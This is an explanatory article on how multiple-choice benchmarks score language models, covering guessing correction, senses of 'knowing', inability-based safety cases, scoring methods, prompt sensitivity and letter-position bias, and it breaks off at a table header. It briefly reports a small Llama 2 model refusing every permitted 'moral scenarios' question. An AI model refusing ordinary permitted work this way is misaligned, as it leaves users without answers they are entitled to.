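# Do multiple-choice tests measure what a language model knows?

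## What a multiple-choice test records and what knowing could mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. To find out which facts and skills a model has picked up, developers and outside researchers often give it a multiple-choice test of hundreds or thousands of questions and count how often it picks the right answer. Companies publish the resulting percentage when they release a model, and readers tend to take it as a measure of how much the model knows. Whether that reading is justified depends on how the percentage is produced and what readers mean by "knows".

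### Tokens, items and benchmarks

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the software chooses a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the text before it (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025, *Inside-Out*). If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4.

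A multiple-choice item consists of a question, called the stem, and several options. One option is correct, and the others, called distractors, are wrong but meant to look plausible. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from high school mathematics: "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are 75 (A), 76 (B), 22 (C) and 23 (D). The answer is B, because the list includes both 25 and 100 and so has one more number than the difference between them. Option A is a good distractor because anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and stops there will choose it. C and D are poor distractors because a glance at the list is enough to rule them out.

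Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on such items by showing it the stem and the lettered options, ending the text with "Answer:", and comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counted as the model's choice. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes one alternative, which compares the probabilities of the answer texts. Either way, the score records only whether the top choice was correct. A model that gives B a probability of 0.97 gets the same mark as one that gives B 0.27 and each of the other letters slightly less.

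The multiple-choice format is much older than language models. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) trace it to a Kansas reading test of 1914 and the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917. Machine scoring later made it cheap enough for schools, universities and driving exams. AI researchers adopted it for much the same reason. A written answer can be right in many wordings ("76", "seventy-six", "there are 76 of them"), so somebody has to judge each one. Experts are slow and expensive, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, whereas a program can compare two letters at no cost and without dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues said they chose the format because generated text is hard to grade. Balepur and colleagues found that multiple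 choice made up 71 percent of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79 percent of those on a popular public leaderboard, although well over 90 percent of what users ask of chatbots calls for free text.

Three of these exams, or benchmarks, come up often. MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues built, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. By the middle of 2024 the leading models all scored 86 to 87 percent on it, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) responded with *MMLU-Pro*, a set of about 12,000 harder questions. A language model wrote extra distractors to increase the number of options from four to ten. Reviewers then removed any distractor that turned out to be correct, so only 83 percent of the questions have ten options and the average is 9.47. GPQA has 448 four-option questions, which specialists in biology, physics and chemistry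 wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with web access and more than half an hour per question got 34 percent of them right, while people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65 percent. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of 198 questions.

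Questions can leak into a model's training text, and answer keys can be wrong. Wang and colleagues' reviewers found 350 wrong answers in the material from MMLU alone. Both problems affect written exams as much as multiple-choice ones, so neither is evidence for or against the format.

### What blind guessing is worth

A person who has never heard of the subject will still get about a quarter of four-option items right. There is a standard way of taking this out of a score. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, where it is right one time in four. Its accuracy *a* is then

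*a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/4,

and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*a* − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4).

With an accuracy of 70 percent, *s* is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60 percent. Out of 100 items, the model knows 60, guesses on the other 40, and gets 10 of those right, for a total of 70 correct answers. For items with *k* options, 1/*k* replaces 1/4. The value of *s* is called the chance-corrected score.

Teachers know the same correction in another form. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as the number right, minus the number wrong divided by one less than the number of options. With four options, three wrong guesses imply one lucky guess among the right answers, so 70 right and 30 wrong again gives 70 − 30/3 = 60. Where the number of options varies, as in MMLU-Pro, the tester can correct each item separately. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one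 loses 1/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options, so blind guessing earns zero on average for any *k*. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand works of art, reports its scores this way.

The correction lowers low scores the most. GPT-3's 43.9 percent on MMLU, a striking result in 2020, falls to 25 percent, while the 86.4 percent that GPT-4 reached in 2023 falls only to 82. The non-experts' 34 percent on GPQA falls to 12. As Frary points out, if every model answers every item and the number of options is fixed, the corrected score is a linear rescaling of the raw score, so the ranking doesn't change. The correction matters only to someone who wants to read the score as an amount of knowledge.

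A model scored by its most probable letter does not guess at random, and will normally choose the same letter if given the same item twice. When it doesn't know the answer, it is still right a quarter of the time on average, because the letter it favours has nothing to do with where the test's author put the answer. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a blind guesser would score between about 19 and 31 percent in 19 attempts out of 20. The correction formula turns that range into about −8 to +8, so it does not remove good luck from an individual result.

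The derivation's assumptions are a bigger problem than sampling error. It assumes that the model either knows an answer or has no idea, that nothing in the options gives the answer away, and that the model doesn't favour a letter that is correct more or less often than the others. Psychometricians doubted these assumptions about test-takers long before anyone applied them to machines. Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, listed partial knowledge and habits of favouring certain positions among the things that undermine the formula's assumptions. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know or guess at random "usually totally implausible".

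Partial knowledge is the most obvious problem for the correction. In the item about the list of numbers, anyone who can see that the answer must be seventy-something can discard two options and has an even chance with the other two. A model in that position on every item would score 50 percent, or 33 after correction, without knowing a single answer. False beliefs lower the score instead. A model that is convinced of a distractor does worse than one with no idea, and *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) proves this for several scoring methods. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would score 70 percent (60 + 10). So would one that knows 40 percent and can rule out half the options on all the other items (40 + 30), and one that knows 64 percent, is firmly wrong about 12, and guesses blindly on the remaining 24 (64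 + 6). All three have a chance-corrected score of 60 percent. The correction is a sensible way to set the zero of the scale, but it would be a mistake to read more into the corrected score.

Frary warns against treating a score corrected for guessing as the score the same person would have got on a fill-in-the-blank test. If a pupil spells 85 of 100 dictated words correctly and the teacher then turns the test into multiple choice, the score will tend to rise even after the correction. This rise has little to do with guessing. People can recognise spellings that they cannot produce, so a pupil can know a word in one sense but not in another. According to Frary, no theory can predict how much the score will rise, so one has to run both tests to find out.

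### Four things "the model knows it" could mean

Researchers have not settled what they mean when they say that a language model "knows" something. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) find that the field uses the word "knowledge" haphazardly. They surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions. An invented example helps distinguish the possible senses. Suppose that an engineer called Ines Varga designed the footbridge at Tarnholm, and that several models learned from texts that included a few pages saying so.

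In the least demanding sense of knowing, a model knows an answer if it can pick it from a list. Asked who designed the bridge, with Varga and three other names as options, one model chooses Varga. This is recognition, which is all that a multiple-choice test can record. The choice may not even show recognition, since the model might have ruled out the other three names because they belonged to famous cathedral architects.

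Without the options, the same model may write "Otto Lind". It then fails at recall, a second sense of knowing, which means writing the answer when asked. Recall is closer to what people usually want from a chatbot, since they seldom have four candidate answers to choose from. Chandak and colleagues show an MMLU-Pro question on which the model DeepSeek v3 picks the correct option but gives a wrong answer when it sees the question without the options.

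A second model writes "Ines Varga" when the question is "Who designed the footbridge at Tarnholm?", but it names Lind when the question is "The Tarnholm footbridge is the work of which engineer?" Real models do this too. Fierro and colleagues describe one that might complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a rewording of the same sentence with Hamburg. One could therefore say that a model knows a fact only if it gives the right answer under every phrasing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this standard in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, and they include reversed questions, such as which bridge Varga designed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a much looser standard and calls a fact accessible if at least one phrasing produces the right answer. Its experimenters tried 30 paraphrases of each question, though the results had mostly stopped changing after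 about ten. The fact about the footbridge is accessible to the second model by this standard, but the model doesn't know it by the stricter one.

A third model picks a distractor from the list and writes "Otto Lind" however anyone asks. Judging by its outputs, it does not know the answer. But researchers with access to its internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, can train a small classifier, called a probe, on other facts to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the probe rates Varga above Lind and every other name, the model stores the fact in a form that an internal measure can read. This is the fourth sense of knowing. Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where an internal measure finds more knowledge than any measure of the outputs does. Some readers will feel that a model does not know a fact it never outputs. Others will reply that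 we say a person really does know a name that is on the tip of their tongue.

The four do not quite form a scale from easy to hard, because meeting a harder one does not always guarantee meeting an easier one. The only guarantee that holds by definition is that a model that writes the answer under every phrasing must write it under any given one. A model that can write "Ines Varga" may still not give the highest probability to the letter beside that name, and a tester who saw only the letter would conclude that the model had never heard of her.

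All of these senses leave open whether a single right answer was luck. Philosophers mostly agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge. Among those Fierro and colleagues discuss, Crispin Sartwell holds that a guess is not even a belief, and Robert Nozick holds that it lacks a justification. The chance correction estimates that about 10 of the 70 right answers were luck, if its assumptions hold, but it can't identify which 10. Repeating each question gives better evidence about individual facts. Calderon and colleagues put each multiple-choice question to a model eight times, shuffling the options so that the right answer appears in each position twice. A model that guessed independently each time would get more than half of the eight right about 3% of the time. But shuffling doesn't remove clues in the wording of the options, as in the cathedral architects example.

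### Safety cases

The sense of "knowing" matters in practice when someone offers a test score as evidence that a model is harmless. Such evidence is usually presented in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Other industries where failures kill people have since adopted them. For AI, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, divide a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument connecting the two. One such argument is that the model cannot do the harmful thing. The *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's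 body for testing advanced AI, observes that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use a capability test to show that a system is safe. Safety cases for AI are still new, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet write a full and correct one for an advanced model. They list the reliability of capability tests among the unsolved problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called safety cases an "aspirational north star". Multiple-choice scores are most reliable for ranking models, but an inability argument depends on the size of the score itself. It works only if a low score means that the model lacks the knowledge in whichever sense the harm would require.

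## How a model's choice is read and scored

A low score can also come from the marking. To mark an answer, testers first have to work out which option the model chose. They do this in three ways, all of which have faults that can raise a score as well as lower it.

### One item, three methods

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) discusses a school science question on identifying minerals. The options are "Weigh the mineral" (A), "Dip the mineral in acid" (B), "Heat the mineral until it melts" (C) and "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" (D). D is correct because many minerals leave a streak of a characteristic colour on an unglazed tile.

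Hendrycks and colleagues used letter scoring on GPT-3. They gave the model the lettered options and counted the most probable next letter as its choice.

Option-likelihood scoring, which testers also call cloze scoring, hides the options. The model sees only the stem, and the tester calculates how probable the text of each option would be as a continuation. Multiplying many probabilities gives tiny numbers, so the usual practice is to add their logarithms. For a stem *q* and an option *a* made up of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ,

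log *P*(*a* | *q*) = log *P*(*t*₁ | *q*) + log *P*(*t*₂ | *q*, *t*₁) + … + log *P*(*t*ₙ | *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁).

The option with the highest sum of token log-probabilities is taken as the model's answer. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so every extra token lowers the sum and puts long options at a disadvantage. Many testers therefore divide the sum by the option's length in characters or tokens. Another correction subtracts the log-probability the option has without the stem, so that an option gets no credit merely for being a common phrase.

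The third method is to have the model write a response to the stem and options. The model often works through the problem first, in text called its thinking, and ends with a choice. A program or another model then extracts that choice from the text.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the text | The same, per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Weigh the mineral | 0.24 | −11.6 | −0.68 |
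| B. Dip the mineral in acid | 0.35 | −13.9 | −0.60 |
| C. Heat the mineral until it melts | 0.10 | −14.7 | −0.47 |
| D. Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile | 0.31 | −28.9 | −0.70 |

Janeiro and colleagues measured the log-probabilities in the table for a small English-language model, but the letter probabilities are illustrative. Letter scoring picks B, the plain sum picks A, and the sum per character picks C. If the model were allowed to write, it might produce a few lines about coloured streaks and end with "so I would go with D". A person would mark that as correct, but a program that searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter would find no match and mark it wrong.

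### When the first token is not the answer

Letter scoring suited GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received. Later models learned to follow instructions and hold conversations, and many begin a reply with "Sure" or a refusal. A tester can still compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the reply, but when the model is about to write something else, the most probable letter may not be the one it goes on to choose.

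*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's most probable letter differs from the answer it writes. Six chat models were given MMLU questions and told to reply with a single letter. For the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models, the two differed on 51.4 percent of items, and its accuracy was 34.9 percent by letter scoring and 41.0 percent by written answers. The largest Llama 2 model followed the instruction better. Its mismatch was 13.2 percent, and its accuracy was 53.9 percent by letter scoring and 55.6 percent by written answers. The prompt could also increase the mismatch. When the instructions for a set of opinion questions included a sample reply reading "Answer: C", the largest model's most probable letter was C about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers varied much more.

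*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, found a larger gap for Google's Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2 percent on MMLU by letter scoring and 50.8 percent by its written answers. After correction for chance, these become 7 and 34 percent, so the first figure alone would suggest that the model knew almost nothing. Gemma usually began its reply by repeating the word "Answer:", so its first token was not an answer letter. Mistral 7B, which usually began with a letter, scored 53.2 and 53.6 percent. The two methods still gave different results for Mistral on about one item in ten, but these differences mostly cancelled out in the total.

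Letter scoring can also give a model a higher score than its written answers would. *My Answer is C* reports that the smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. Its written answers therefore scored zero, while letter scoring recorded a choice for every question and counted the correct ones. Which result is fairer depends on the purpose of the test. A refusal is a failure if the tester wants to know what the model will tell a user, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

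### Likelihood depends on the wording of the options

Option-likelihood scoring doesn't use the answer letters, but it depends on the exact wording of each option. An unusual wording of a true answer can easily be less probable than a common wording of a false one. In the mineral item, the text of option A was more than 30 million times as probable as the text of option D.

It is usually hard to tell how much of a difference between two models comes from such effects, because the models have also learned different things. Janeiro and colleagues, mainly at Meta, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on the same content in different words. One learned from English educational web pages, another from a machine translation of those pages into Spanish, and a third from pages machine-translated into Spanish and back into English. The English and Spanish models came in three sizes,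 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), and the model trained on retranslated text came only in the smallest. Each language had its own way of splitting text into tokens, so that the same amount of text took the same number of tokens in both.

The two English models are the easiest to compare because they were evaluated on the same tests in the same language. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original model scored 72.3 percent and the retranslated one 70.0. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the scores were 44.5 and 40.1. The gap between English and Spanish on MMLU was 2.7 to 3.8 points, depending on the size of the model.

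In one comparison of the small English and Spanish models on ARC-Easy, adjusting for length widened the English model's lead from 5.3 points with the plain sum to 5.9 per character and 8.0 per token. Subtracting the option's probability without the stem still left a lead of 4.4 points. When the two models had to write the answers themselves, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent.

The proposed remedy, ParaEval, uses another language model to write roughly five paraphrases of every option. The tester scores every version and gives each option the score of its most probable version. In the mineral item, the most probable version of option D is "Streak test", with a log-probability of −10.6. This is higher than −11.6 for "Weigh the mineral" and −12.1 for "Melt it", so the model now gets the item right. Across ARC-Easy, the gap between the two English models shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag,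 the original model went from leading by 4.4 points to trailing by 1.3. On MMLU, the gap between the largest English and Spanish models shrank from 3.4 points to 0.4.

ParaEval can lower scores as well as raise them. On ARC-Easy, it turned 102 of the small English model's wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. In one item about speed at depth, the model had correctly preferred "They slow down" to "They speed up". When the options were reworded as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", it very slightly preferred the second. Its original correct answer depended more on the wording than on any knowledge of the subject.

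The distractors need paraphrases as much as the correct answer does. When Janeiro and colleagues paraphrased only the correct answers, the small English model's MMLU score rose from 33.3 to 62.5 percent. But each correct answer then had up to six chances to be the most probable text, while each distractor had one.

These experiments are good evidence that wording affects the score, but weaker evidence that the best paraphrase measures knowledge. "Streak test" is the name of the procedure, not just a common way of saying "drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", and a model could associate that name with minerals without knowing what the test involves. People checked only 20 paraphrases in each language. ParaEval also narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores in existing open models, for example from 4.4 to 3.1 points for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the harder ARC-Challenge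 questions. But those models did not learn the same things in both languages, so nobody knows how large the gap should be.

### Finding the choice in a written answer

Reading what the model writes avoids both problems and lets the model reason before it answers. The scorer still has to find the choice in the text. The simplest way is to use a program that searches for patterns, such as "The answer is" followed by a letter.

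*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to complete the sentence "A desert environment is". The right option is C, "arid and parched". The model wrote a few sentences about low rainfall and concluded that "the most probable answer may be C". Pattern matching found no answer, letter scoring gave A, and human readers gave C. When the researchers required a fixed format, the model wrote "Answer: D", and every method correctly read this as D, the wrong option "dry, damp, and lush".

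They then tested eight models of up to 8 billion parameters on a corrected selection of MMLU questions. The patterns failed to find an answer in 0.6 percent of replies when the prompt prescribed a format, 5.5 percent when it left the format open, and 8.2 percent when it asked the model to think first. In science and mathematics, the failure rate with thinking was 11.3 percent. A missed answer counts as wrong, so marking with patterns can hide the benefit of thinking. When the patterns were used to extract answers, the models scored 57.6 percent with thinking and 57.7 percent with a fixed format and no thinking. With xFinder, a language model trained to extract choices from text, the scores were 60.3 and 58.0 percent.

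Extractors like xFinder make the opposite error of extracting an answer from a reply that has no valid one. One model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then answered "Answer: B. Africa". Human annotators treated such replies as invalid. Molfese and colleagues created 1,000 replies whose reasoning contradicted their conclusion, and the larger version of xFinder flagged only 1.9 percent of them.

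The extractor also sometimes answered the question itself. In one test with replies that chose no option, it still returned one for 59 percent of the MMLU items, and 68 percent of those options were correct, compared with about 25 percent expected from guessing. A model under test could therefore get credit for answers the extractor supplied.

### Wording and layout of the prompt

Scores also change when the tester alters the prompt but not the substance of the question. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report some of the newest measurements on commercial models in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos, stray characters, added context and paraphrases, and asked each model to write the letter of its answer. In a sample checked for accuracy, 99.8 percent of the altered questions kept all the crucial information.

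For each kind of change to the prompt, researchers recorded the drop from the original score to the score on the worst variant. Typos and other changes to words or spacing lowered the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking and might do better with more. Stray characters before and after the prompt lowered these two models' scores by less than 2 points, but lowered the score of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6. Layout matters most when the prompt contains worked examples. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between the examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

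*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger ranges for eight open models, using about 20 rewordings of each question. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered 81.2 percent of a sample of MMLU questions correctly in their original wording. It answered 97.0 percent correctly under at least one wording and 23.4 percent correctly under every wording.

These extremes are less alarming than they look. Someone who guessed independently 20 times on a four-option question would be right at least once 99.7 percent of the time. A model with a 95 percent chance of answering each wording correctly would get all 20 right only 36 percent of the time, if the chances were independent.

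The effect of a single type of rewording is easier to interpret. Across the eight models and three benchmarks, Thakur and colleagues found that adding blank space turned 11.7 percent of right answers wrong, and splitting a problem into a string of smaller questions turned 48.9 percent wrong. Restating a problem in the style of a computer program turned 41.2 percent of right answers wrong but also turned 21.6 percent of wrong answers right. Language models, not people, checked that the rewordings kept the same answer, so some of the new errors may come from faulty rewordings.

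*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) compared the effects of prompt layout, option order, and scoring method. Twelve open models answered the same 3,679 questions under 26 combinations of these choices, and the score of Google's gemma4-31b ranged from 31 to 89 percent. The scoring method made the most difference. On average, the models got 60 percent of the questions right under every order of the options, 40 percent under every layout, and 31 percent under both written-answer and option-likelihood scoring. Mixtral 8x7B came eleventh of the twelve in the standard written test but was one of the top two under option-likelihood scoring.

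Part of this difference arises because option-likelihood scoring hides the options from the model, which changes the task itself. Parupudi also did not separate wrong answers from answers that the program could not read. Gemma4-31b always ranked first when the labels were plain letters, but always ranked below qwen3-14b when they were digits. Digits may have confused the model, or the program may have failed to recognise its replies, and the scores would look the same either way.

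Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of language models' apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from flawed methods of reading their answers. They tested the same questions with 12 prompts that differed in their instructions and labels. When they scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities it gave the options, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared Gemma 2's written answers with the answer key, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

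The result is convincing for total scores, but individual answers varied more. When human markers checked 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, Gemma 2 was right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12 on only 52 percent of them. The result also doesn't contradict *Brittlebench*, because the typos and paraphrases there changed the text of the question itself.

### Which methods testers use now

Evaluators now usually score chat models by reading the choice the model writes. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) scores 31 models this way, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with prompts based on Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Letter scoring is of little use for models that think before they answer, because the letter comes at the end. Probability-based methods also require access to the model's probabilities, and Hua and colleagues applied them only to the four open models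 among their seven.

Written choices also allow other marking rules. *Check The Scoreboard* tries several, including one that asks the model to list the options it believes are wrong. The model earns credit for each distractor it lists, but gets nothing if it lists the correct answer. This rule gives some credit for partial knowledge, which ordinary accuracy cannot do. It also changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the ordinary prompt did.

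Option-likelihood scoring remains common for models that have not yet learned to chat, and for checks during training, because it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Parupudi notes that it is the default in widely used evaluation software. Some test suites use more than one method. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), which tests models in Finnish, scores many of its tasks both with the options hidden and with the options shown, using five prompts for each. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes OLMES as an attempt at standardisation that highlights choices like prompt format and the adjustment of probabilities. But according to Parupudi, papers often don't report which scoring method they used. Without that information, and a count of the replies that the program could not read, a reader cannot tell how much of a low score is due to the model.

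## Preferences for particular letters and positions

Even when a program reads every answer correctly, a model's choice can depend on things unrelated to the question. A model may favour the letter A regardless of which answer it labels (letter bias), or favour whichever option comes first (position bias). In an ordinary test the first option is always labelled A, so these two biases have the same effect on the score.

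### Moving the correct answer

A tester can check for either bias by putting the correct answer at A in every question, then at B in every question, and so on. A model that chose answers only by their content would score the same each time.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and a five-option test of common sense. Nineteen were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which they marked by letter scoring. They marked the other, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, by the first token it wrote. The table gives the MMLU accuracy of three of the models, in percent.

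| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama trails GPT-3.5 by 14 points in the original order but leads by 3 when every correct answer is at A. The preferences also differ between models. Llama does best when the correct answer is at A, Falcon at D and GPT-3.5 at C. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of different sizes trained on the same data, although a given model tended to have similar preferences across subjects.

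### Letter or position

Moving the answer changes both its letter and its position. To separate the two effects, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that the options might appear in the order B, D, A, C. Any remaining preference for a letter could not then come from its position. In another version, they removed the labels, leaving only position.

Zheng and colleagues measured the bias by calculating the share of questions the model got right among those whose correct answer was A, then doing the same for the other letters. The standard deviation of these shares is zero if the model does equally well at every letter. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. Across all 20 models, removing the labels lowered the standard deviation by an average of 6.4 points. They concluded that letter bias was the larger cause and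 that position bias was real but irregular.

The evidence is cleaner for GPT-3.5 than for the open models. Without labels there is no letter to score, so the researchers switched the open models to option-likelihood scoring, and some of the improvement may come from that switch. The two largest Llama 2 models didn't improve, and the standard deviation for the 70-billion-parameter one rose from 4.1 to 4.9.

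Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested newer models and reached the opposite conclusion, that the bias was mainly one of position. He showed them the four options of questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges but hid the question. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2 percent of the time when the labels were Latin letters, 9.8 percent when they were Cyrillic letters and 9.0 percent when they were digits. The label made more difference to how often it chose the last option, which was 41.5, 47.7 and 31.0 percent of the time, respectively.

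Relabelling of this kind can't show whether the bias comes from labels or positions. A, its Cyrillic counterpart and 1 are different tokens, but each is the first label in a familiar series, so a model could be avoiding either the first label or the first position. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's bias survived a switch to digits or lower-case letters, but they attributed it to the labels because it nearly disappeared when they removed them. Shuffling the labels is a better test, but Ovcharov did not report one. The relative size of the two biases may also differ between 2023 and 2026 models.

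### PriDe: dividing out the preference

For a tester who only wants a fair score, it makes little difference which bias is at work. PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, removes both together. It assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is the product of a prior, which is the model's preference for that letter and its position before it considers the content, and the evidence, which is how well the content beside the letter seems to answer the question:

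*P*(letter *i*) = prior(*i*) × evidence(content at *i*) / *Z*.

*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model's priors for the letters A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and its evidence for the contents of the four options is 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding evidence gives 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.26, gives probabilities of 0.46, 0.31, 0.15 and 0.08. The model picks A, although its evidence favours B.

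A tester who knew the priors could divide them out again. 0.46/0.4 is 1.15 and 0.31/0.2 is 1.54, so B wins. But the tester sees only the probabilities. PriDe finds the priors by moving the contents round the letters, one step at a time, until each content has stood beside each letter once. If *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* are the four contents, the model in the example gives these probabilities:

| Order of contents | A | B | C | D |
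|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w, x, y, z* | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| *x, y, z, w* | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| *y, z, w, x* | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| *z, w, x, y* | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *P*(letter *i*) = log prior(*i*) + log evidence(content at *i*) − log *Z*.

Now average each column over the four orders. Every letter has met every content exactly once, so the average of the evidence term is the same for all four letters. *Z* changes from row to row, but within a row it is the same for every letter, so it also adds the same amount to each column's average. What differs between the columns is the prior alone:

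average of log *P*(letter *i*) = log prior(*i*) + constant.

Undoing the logarithm gives 0.356 for A and 0.178 for each of the others. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the calculation recovers the example's priors without using the answer key.

An alternative is to ask every question in several orders and average the probability that each option's content receives. In the example, *x* averages 0.39 and *w* averages 0.30, so this method also finds the option that the evidence favours. But it takes four runs per question with the four orders in the table, and 24 with every possible order. PriDe reorders only a small sample of the questions, averages the priors from that sample, and applies them to the rest. With a 5 percent sample and four orders, it needs an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 runs per question.

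PriDe requires less computation than averaging over four orders of the options, but it removes less of the bias. On ARC-Challenge, PriDe with a 5 percent sample lowered the standard deviation between letters by 5.6 points on average and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging over four orders lowered the standard deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Part of that larger accuracy gain probably comes from combining four attempts at each question, which tends to help regardless of letter bias.

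PriDe also depends on the assumptions that the evidence for an option does not change with the order of the options and that the preference is much the same from one question to the next. Zheng and colleagues found that priors from one subject worked reasonably well in others, but accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The method also needs probabilities. These were not available from GPT-3.5, so the researchers estimated them from 100 sampled answers per prompt.

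The formula also explains why the same preference can decide one question and have no effect on another. In the example, the prior for A is twice the prior for B, so B wins only if its evidence is more than twice as strong. A model that knows the answer is B will usually have evidence that strong, but a model that is unsure between the two often won't. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence.

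### Connecting an option to its letter

To answer with a letter, a model has to judge which option is best and then produce that option's label. The second step, known as symbol binding, can fail even when the first succeeds. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) show a science question on which Google's Gemma 3 12B reasoned towards the right option but gave the wrong letter. When they replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the text of the answer, the model's conclusion matched its reasoning.

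Some interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, has looked for the source of these biases. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) mentions two examples. One analyzed the internal workings behind GPT-2's tendency to anchor on a particular answer, and the other reduced bias by removing the internal nodes responsible for it. If removing a few components reduces a preference, then the preference is at least partly separate from the model's knowledge of the subject, as PriDe assumes. The two may still be partly linked, and finding the source of a bias doesn't explain how a model selects the right letter when it answers correctly.

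### How large the bias is now

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the answer-moving experiment with recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. It used MMLU in English and a translated sample in four other languages. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions for the correct answer. None of the models used thinking mode, but for the last three columns they were prompted to reason step by step.

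| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
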